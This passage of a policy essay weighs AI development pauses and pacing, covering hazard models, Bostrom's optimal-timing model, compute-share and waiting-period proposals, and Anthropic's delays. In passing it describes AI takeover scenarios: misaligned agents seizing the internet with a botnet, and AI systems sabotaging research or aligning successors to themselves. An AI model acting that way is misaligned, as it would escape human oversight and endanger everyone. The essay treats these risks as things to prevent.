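- **S** is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with safety research. Each addition of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves both kinds of hazard.

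During a pause the rate of advance is zero, so the step hazard vanishes while the state hazard continues.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over all the months. It can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. A catastrophe of this kind can happen only once, so each month's hazard counts only if the world has survived until then. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of 11%.

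This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when a company slows down. The company has half of the capability range left to cover, and at full speed it covers a tenth of the range each month. The state hazard is 0.02 a month, and the step hazard is 0.2 per unit of capability.

| | Full speed | Half speed, nothing learned | Half speed, with knowledge that halves the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
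| Months needed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Hazard per month | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Total state hazard | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total step hazard | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 18% | 26% | 14% |

In the middle column, the monthly risk is lower than at full speed, but the total risk over the period is higher. A government that looked only at the monthly risk would wrongly conclude that the slowdown had worked.

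### From 75% to 40%

Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The project judges that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and have a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. It also judges that outside risk assessments, combined with a government limit on risk, would lower the chance to about 40%. Gan adds the assumption that the chance would also be about 40% with a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues with its usual share of the company's computing power.

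A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. Suppose that each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. After 12 months, 0.356 of it remains. The year of waiting adds a state hazard of 0.018, so the total is

1.386 × 0.356 + 0.018 = 0.511,

and 1 − e^(−0.511) is 40%.

The calculation shows how productive someone must believe safety research is to accept both of the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan calls this the fitted productivity and compares everything else with it. The calculation is not evidence that a year's pause would work, because Gan chose the figure of 8.3% to make the answer come out at 40%.

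Other people think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 5–10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Gan then reruns the scenario with risks of 25%, 10% and 5% at full speed. If the pause cuts cumulative hazard in the same proportion as before, the risks fall to about 10%, 4% and 2%.

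Waiting costs so little in this example because the pause comes while the systems are still weak. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of takeoff. The value of a short pause at any point is

(share of hazard removed per month × hazard still to come) − hazard of standing still.

At the start, the value of a pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 per month, where 0.086 is the continuous rate equivalent to 8.3% a month. The value falls over time because the system the company holds during a pause is more dangerous and less danger lies ahead for the pause to reduce. After month 15.9 the value is negative, and a pause makes catastrophe more likely.

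Gan also examines what happens if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, permanently cutting the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research from 50% to 7.7% raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the company spends longer at every dangerous level. But a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points. In the model, the company's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so it later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed, which is the middle row of the table for ζ. If a sudden rush is more dangerous than that, the pause could raise the risk.

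### The minimum time for learning

Gan asks when a government can promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a set limit and that development will not fall so far behind that a rival country takes the lead. In the scenario, the limit is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed may last at most 30.

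Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the limit. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.

More computing power speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. In the model, half of the usual progress needs no dedicated chips, and the rest grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Raising that share from the usual 5% to 100% makes learning only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74 times as fast. At that rate one halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take about 17 months, which is within the 30 months allowed.

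If safety research is less productive than the fitted value, the minimum rises in proportion:

| Productivity compared with the fitted value | Minimum learning time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months |
| 0.75 | 23 months |
| 0.57 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 34 months |
| 0.25 | 69 months |

If productivity is below 0.57, no government rule can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. Changing the order of the work doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the company puts all its chips into safety throughout. A productivity above 0.57 doesn't guarantee success either, because the company also needs some chips to develop the new systems.

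These thresholds are the same when the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because Gan tightens the monthly limit to match. At 5% the limit is 0.0018 a month, so people who think the risk is small get the same thresholds only if they also insist on a much stricter limit. The original limit would be far easier to meet.

### Learning first and developing afterwards

Gan proposes a way to keep both promises. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and develops no stronger AI. It then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed, but a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, it can do this with 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%, and it uses the other 87.5% for safety research.

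Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as fitted. The risk of catastrophe is 8% at that level and 2% at the fitted productivity. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted productivity, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that none exists.

This safety leaves customers without service until takeoff ends in month 30, so they lose everything the company would have provided in the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13% of the value, because most of it comes after takeoff, when systems are much better and chips are more plentiful. If a full-speed takeoff would last 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss rises to 43%.

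A government that was sure of the fitted productivity could choose a version that takes less value from customers. The company would learn for 7.5 months and then divide its computing power between capabilities research (21%), safety research (40%) and customers (39%). Customers would lose 4.1% of the value they get over five years, though still about half of the value they get in the first two. The risk of catastrophe would be 8% instead of 2%.

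The order of the work greatly affects the risk of catastrophe. Gan also simulates a company that develops at full speed until it reaches the risk limit, then slows down just enough to stay below it. At the fitted productivity, this company also keeps both promises, but it has a 64.5% chance of catastrophe because it spends many months close to the limit. The company that learns first spends most of takeoff far below it. A monthly limit is therefore a poor measure of safety unless someone also adds up the risk across months.

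### Three assumptions behind the result

The case for learning first depends heavily on whether knowledge gained from weaker systems protects people from stronger ones. The comparison of 2028 and 2050 involves the same uncertainty about how much early work still applies. If half of the knowledge loses its value during takeoff, the learn-first policy needs safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value Gan assumes, so it fails even if that value is correct.

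Gan compares different starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the chips from capabilities research go to safety:

| How safety research behaves | Best month to start | Reduction in risk from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity constant, all knowledge kept | 0 | 60 points |
| Productivity triples during takeoff, all knowledge kept | 0 | 60 points |
| Productivity constant, half of knowledge kept | 2.1 | 44 points |
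| Productivity triples, half of knowledge kept | 9.2 | 48 points |

In this scenario, research done at the start protects against more of the danger. So even if safety research is more productive with better models to study, as many people argue, that isn't enough to justify postponing the pause. Postponing it helps noticeably only if early knowledge also goes out of date, and even then it gains only three points over starting immediately. Losing half of the knowledge does far more damage than starting the pause in the wrong month.

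The model also treats rivals only as a fixed deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped advancing. But the rival might speed up when it saw the leader pause, or might agree to slow down too. The rival's own systems could also cause a catastrophe, and the 8% and 2% don't include that risk. If a careless rival catches up while the leader makes its own systems very safe, the world's risk may fall by much less than the model implies.

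The assumption about productivity is the weakest, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. No one knows how to convert benchmark scores from experiments with automated safety researchers into a level of risk.

A wrong guess about productivity can reverse the effect of a rule. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the company that slows down only at the limit ends up with a higher risk than if it had never slowed down, because it has to go so slowly that it accumulates danger for years. The rule raises the risk from 75% to 95% when Gan keeps the full-speed risk unchanged, and from 97.9% to 98.6% when Gan lets weaker research raise the full-speed risk too.

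To limit the hazard, a government would also need to know how large it is. Outside reviewers have found that a leading company's methods might not detect a higher risk, so an assessor could easily approve a system whose true hazard was several times the limit.

### Where the danger peaks

Gan counts danger only until the end of takeoff, assuming that the resulting AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) offers a way to question this. The "safety tax" is the amount that developers have to invest in safety to avoid disaster. The paper lets this tax vary with the capability of the technology, which combines the idea of solving alignment once and for all with the idea of a constant, permanent tax.

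For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low at first, highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent systems, and lower again after that. Systems about as clever as people would struggle to build an independent base of power or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret. By the time AI is vastly superhuman, researchers will probably have found ways to build minds that need little oversight. In between, systems are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, but methods for making them safe may still be immature.

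The middle period is also when progress in safety and capabilities research could diverge most. Before it, AI's ability to automate different fields improves only at human speed, so no field can get far ahead of the others. After it, AI can automate almost anything, and the balance depends mainly on how companies allocate their chips. In the middle period, AI may be superhuman at one kind of research and still poor at another. That could favour safety, but Cotton-Barratt thinks capabilities research is more likely to lead because it has better metrics. He expects this advantage to fade once AI systems understand a field well enough to judge work in it without simple metrics.

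If Cotton-Barratt is right, Gan stops counting risk at about the point where the worst danger begins. Gan also tests a version in which state hazard continues after takeoff and gradually declines, with the total risk at full speed still set at 75%. Slowing down only at the limit then lowers the risk by 52 percentage points instead of 10, because the knowledge gained during a late slowdown also protects the period afterwards. When a company should use a limited amount of delay therefore depends on when the danger peaks. If most of it comes after takeoff, a late slowdown is much less wasteful than it appears in Gan's main scenario.

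### How long should people now alive wait?

State hazard is much higher if it includes ordinary deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may help, but the patient could die in the meantime.

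Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it goes well and cures ageing. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

People can also wait for safety research to lower that chance. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone and g the yearly rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). On Bostrom's assumptions, another moment of waiting increases life expectancy as long as

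g × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is the improvement in the chance of a successful launch. The right side is the loss from people dying before they can benefit. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, and the risk at which this happens doesn't depend on how high the risk was at the start. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the inequality:

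| Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch can be the better choice when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. Fast progress soon lowers the risk, so a long wait is unnecessary. If research barely lowers the risk, waiting would do little to make the launch safer, and people would die in the meantime.

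Some of these results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the basic model. The best wait becomes 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It returns to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and rises to 4.4 years if people also value extra years less the more they already have. The results for fast safety progress hardly change, so the productivity of safety research matters as much here as it does for Gan.

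For many settings, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In Gan's main scenario, it is better to pause at the beginning. The two conclusions differ partly because Bostrom expects unusually good opportunities for safety work in the last stage, when researchers can study the finished system, while in Gan's main scenario research is equally productive throughout. Bostrom's order is harder for safety researchers who need years of preparation, and it requires a company to stop when its system is most valuable. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

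The larger disagreement is about whose deaths count. A yearly death rate of 1 in 40 is 25,000 times McAleese's figure for natural existential risk, so someone worried about human extinction would see little harm in a delay, while someone who counts only people now alive would see a great deal. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. No one who gives those generations much weight would accept a launch with a 69% risk of extinction just because safety research was slow.

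Even for people now alive, the argument for speed depends on having no other way to live much longer. *Superintelligence 27* points out that they should fear catastrophe more once other technologies offer a fair chance of greatly extending life. In Bostrom's model, if ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, and safety research lowered the risk by 10% a year, people should wait to launch advanced AI until the risk fell to about 4% instead of 19%. If the risk started at 50%, they would wait 24 years instead of nine.

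## What deliberate delays would buy

AI companies have so far adopted much shorter delays than those in these models. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and it has postponed one large training run by at least six weeks. Both are examples of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it.

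The idea has support inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that because nobody knows what pacing would involve, its opponents attack things its supporters don't want, and some supporters promise benefits it would never deliver.

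### Four ways to slow research down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, sets out four options, and each limits something different.

The simplest deliberate delay is a temporary pause. A government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training or experiments. Human researchers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might generate training data and store it for later. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

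A government could also require AI companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, slowing its training runs, experiments and AI researchers. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used its safety chips to improve capabilities would be sharing the improvement with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to stop it leaking, which would make the experiments less relevant. The proposal therefore starts with a safety share of about 5% and raises it once the rules work.

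A waiting period restricts which models can do the research without restricting chips. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have the largest effect if takeoff were otherwise fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. The waiting period would also delay when AI systems could sabotage research or align their successors to themselves.

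annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a version with shorter waits of 10 to 90 days. The developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and may then use that version only for safety testing until the time is up. Training can continue in the meantime. If the rule blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and untried improvements to the algorithms would pile up.

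The last option is a cap on assessed risk. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would enforce a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month. Companies could advance quickly whenever they could show that doing so was safe, and would have a reason to choose safer designs even if these were less efficient. In August, the AI Futures Project considered this the ideal system if governments could run it well.

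By November, the group's blog had published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which compares using such a system now to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under pressure to keep going, companies would probably carry on as before, but with official approval. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which is a good reason to take this argument seriously.

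The options also add time at different stages. A fixed limit on chips adds most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, whereas a rule about older models adds more of its time later. The AI Futures Project prefers later time because rushing is more dangerous then and AI systems can do more of the safety work. In Gan's main scenario, early time was worth more because knowledge gained at the start reduced all the danger that followed.

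### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's measures follow two essays by its chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. Second, the attack on Hugging Face made him fear that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

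The September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing more generally. The speed limit would start as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

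The training delay has a different purpose. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision.

### Why a 60-day wait causes a 126-day delay

Lifland and Gould and Bostock have estimated how far waiting periods would push back later milestones. Both used the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, so their results are not independent. The first two columns of results come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock:

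| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI better than top experts | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty. For the longer wait, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous.

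A single wait delays research by less than the length of the wait because research doesn't stop. As Gould and Bostock explain, it continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much as they would have done in 30 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 30 days.

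The total delay can still exceed 60 days because the wait applies to every new model. Four models that each double the speed of research cost 30 days apiece, or 120 days in all, which is close to Gould and Bostock's figure. Smaller improvements cost less each time, but there are more of them. If models improve in many small steps, the total delay is roughly

length of the wait × ln(total increase in research speed),

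where ln is the natural logarithm. This approximation works best when the wait is short compared with the time research takes to double in speed. If research becomes 14 times as fast over the whole period, a 14-day wait causes a delay of 14 × ln 14, or about 37 days. The formula also explains why the milestones that come later in takeoff move further back, since research has sped up more by then.

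Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler estimate of 84 days, more than twice the modelled delay. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would lead to the point of no return and that all progress would stop during a 14-day wait for each one. He considered this figure optimistic, and still hopelessly inadequate.

Anthropic's six-week training delay has even less effect on the pace of research. According to Lifland, it pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Other research continues during the six weeks, so many improvements that would have gone into a November model can go into a January one. But Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment work, and if that work succeeds, it may be far more valuable than a three-day delay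 in dangerous capabilities.

A limit on computing power would delay AI longer than any of these. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the rapid part of takeoff by a year. They still think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

### How many years are enough?

Amodei hopes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, partly because of what researchers can learn from today's models. Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals would not gain that much time, whether or not that would be enough. A 60-day wait gains about four months. An agency could lengthen the wait, and an international agreement could add more time, but neither exists yet.

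Lifland thinks safety researchers need many years, and he calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous". The American lead over China is much shorter than the time he thinks researchers need, so he concludes that making the risk very small probably requires an international agreement.

The two positions depend heavily on how productive safety research is. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and that safety research halves it at a steady rate. Both assumptions are invented:

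| Time needed to halve the risk | Risk after 1 year | Risk after 2 years | Time until the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.8% | 0.01% | 11 months |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 3% | 2.8 years |
| 1 year | 25% | 12.5% | 5.6 years |
| 3 years | 40% | 31% | 17 years |

If research halves the risk every year, Amodei is right that two years would greatly reduce it, and Lifland is right that making it very small would take much longer. But Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and Lifland reads the second essay as saying that this would not depend on an international agreement. If domestic measures can gain only about a year, cutting the risk from 50% to 1% in that time means halving it about every two months. If the risk starts at 5%, it needs to halve only every five months. So a person can be optimistic about a short delay either because they expect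 safety research to go very well or because they never thought the danger was large.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies another source of optimism, which he calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment: careful work and moderate caution are enough to make the risks acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the theory for future systems without arguing for it. A few extra months may let companies do the work properly if they already know what to do. But if they still have to discover how to align superintelligence, they can't schedule the discovery.

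The experiments with automated safety researchers support Amodei's view that current models make research productive, at least when the failures being studied can be measured. To be persuaded, Lifland would need to see similar progress on hidden failures.

In an essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith asks a less demanding question, which is when one more year of delay is worthwhile. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that existential risks other than AI amount to about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year of delay would need to lower the risk from misaligned AI by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. In the slowest row of the table, the first year of delay lowers that risk by 10 percentage points.

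Later years of delay are harder to justify. Once the risk in that row has fallen to 1%, another year removes only 0.2 percentage points. That is still more than the other existential risks, but less than the yearly death rate, so someone concerned only with people now alive would have stopped waiting by then. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations and expects a wise, well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years. But he criticises advocates who would hold AI back until there is a formal proof of safety or a near-universal consensus, because other dangers continue in the meantime, such as engineered pandemics, which may become more likely as weaker AI spreads.

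### Would rivals catch up?

A company can slow down while it is ahead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Few companies have much of a lead. Amodei puts the gap between American companies at a few months or less, and their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A company that drops out can still publish safety research, but its competitors will go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid. Häggström thinks Anthropic should delay anyway, on the principle that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to postpone it.

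Domestic regulation would slow all the companies in a country together but leave other countries free to race. Carlsmith is more hopeful about it than about international agreements. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at about four to eight months, but it expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing might give China the same capabilities almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could lengthen America's lead.

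Two countries might also slow down together. Carlsmith argues that their choice may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will. People often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

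To see when this works, suppose your country values a surviving world that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 50, and a shared one at 75. Suppose also that each side wins half the time if both rush. These are the expected values for your country:

| | Rival slows down | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country slows down | 67.5 | 20 |
| Your country rushes | 50 | 35 |

Your country should slow down if its rival slows down and rush if its rival rushes, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. A government that assumes the other side will cheat may cause the race it fears. But if your country considers a world led by its rival worthless and a shared one worth 50, slowing down together is worth 45 and rushing alone is worth 50. Your country would then rush whatever its rival did, and the prisoner's dilemma returns.

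Some leaders may also think the danger from AI is imaginary, and they would race no matter what others did. Carlsmith also worries that successful international restraint tends to concentrate power over AI in fewer hands, and that a badly designed agreement could give authoritarian governments an advantage.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland and his colleagues would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

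### Can safety research continue without better models?

If nobody trains stronger models, safety researchers may run out of useful things to study. Amodei thinks this was a good objection to the pause that many people called for in 2023. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". The objection would apply again if a delay lasted long enough for researchers to learn all they could from those models.

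Carlsmith would design the restraint around this problem. He sees its main purpose as making time for alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. He favours safety standards for each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step when developers meet them, rather than one long pause. Someone would have to judge whether developers had met the standards, so his proposal faces Westover's objection to risk caps.

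A complete shutdown would be simpler to define, but it would prevent much of this research. A shutdown makes more sense to people who expect alignment research on current kinds of AI to fail, or who fear that it would also advance capabilities. Some of them would use the time to enhance human researchers instead.

### What happens when a delay ends?

Chip production can continue during a slowdown, so if the restrictions collapse, companies could turn all the accumulated computing power to capabilities research and advance very quickly. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder" and considers it a bigger problem for long international agreements than for a domestic slowdown of about a year. Its plan for an agreement with China includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with it. Leicht similarly argues that pausing and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder.

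Requiring companies to serve more customers puts the extra chips to use, but a company could switch them back to research when the rule ended. Governments could raise the permitted research share gradually, which would help if the rule's end were planned, but not if the rule broke down suddenly.

wolajacy's fear of an AI winter is the opposite worry, that progress might never resume. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people would not forget about a technology with such large benefits. Both worries could be reasonable for different kinds of pause, but the same pause is unlikely to cause both a lasting collapse in investment and a sudden leap forward.

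### Who uses the extra months?

A delay gives safety researchers more time, but they also need chips. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, the share of a company's computing power that goes to research other than capabilities, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. A year at the new share provides the same amount of computing power as 2.75 years at the old one. At the 25% minimum that the AI Futures Project proposed, a year would provide more than six years' worth, though with diminishing returns. A 14-day wait, by contrast, adds about 37 days and doesn't require a company to give safety research more chips.

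The wording of a waiting period affects whether safety researchers can use a new model before capabilities researchers do. Anthropic has promised not to use a new model for research that aims to improve capabilities, so its safety researchers can use it immediately while capabilities researchers use an older one. Under annawang's rule, a new model may be used only for safety testing, so automated safety research would have to wait too. This stricter rule is easier to enforce, because a company can't pass off capabilities research as safety research, but safety research loses its head start. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research from its own version, unless companies could exploit the exemption too easily.

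People are harder to supply than chips. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Within six weeks, experienced engineers could probably help secure a model's weights, but they are less likely to acquire the research judgement that Africa considers scarce.

Governments could use the time too. Dean and Larsen want to use the year their cap would provide to set up a more durable system, such as an international agreement. Lifland thinks even the 14-day wait has some value as practice. The AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government also start testing a safety minimum of 5–20% of computing power now, because they still have to work out what companies would publish and what they could keep secret.
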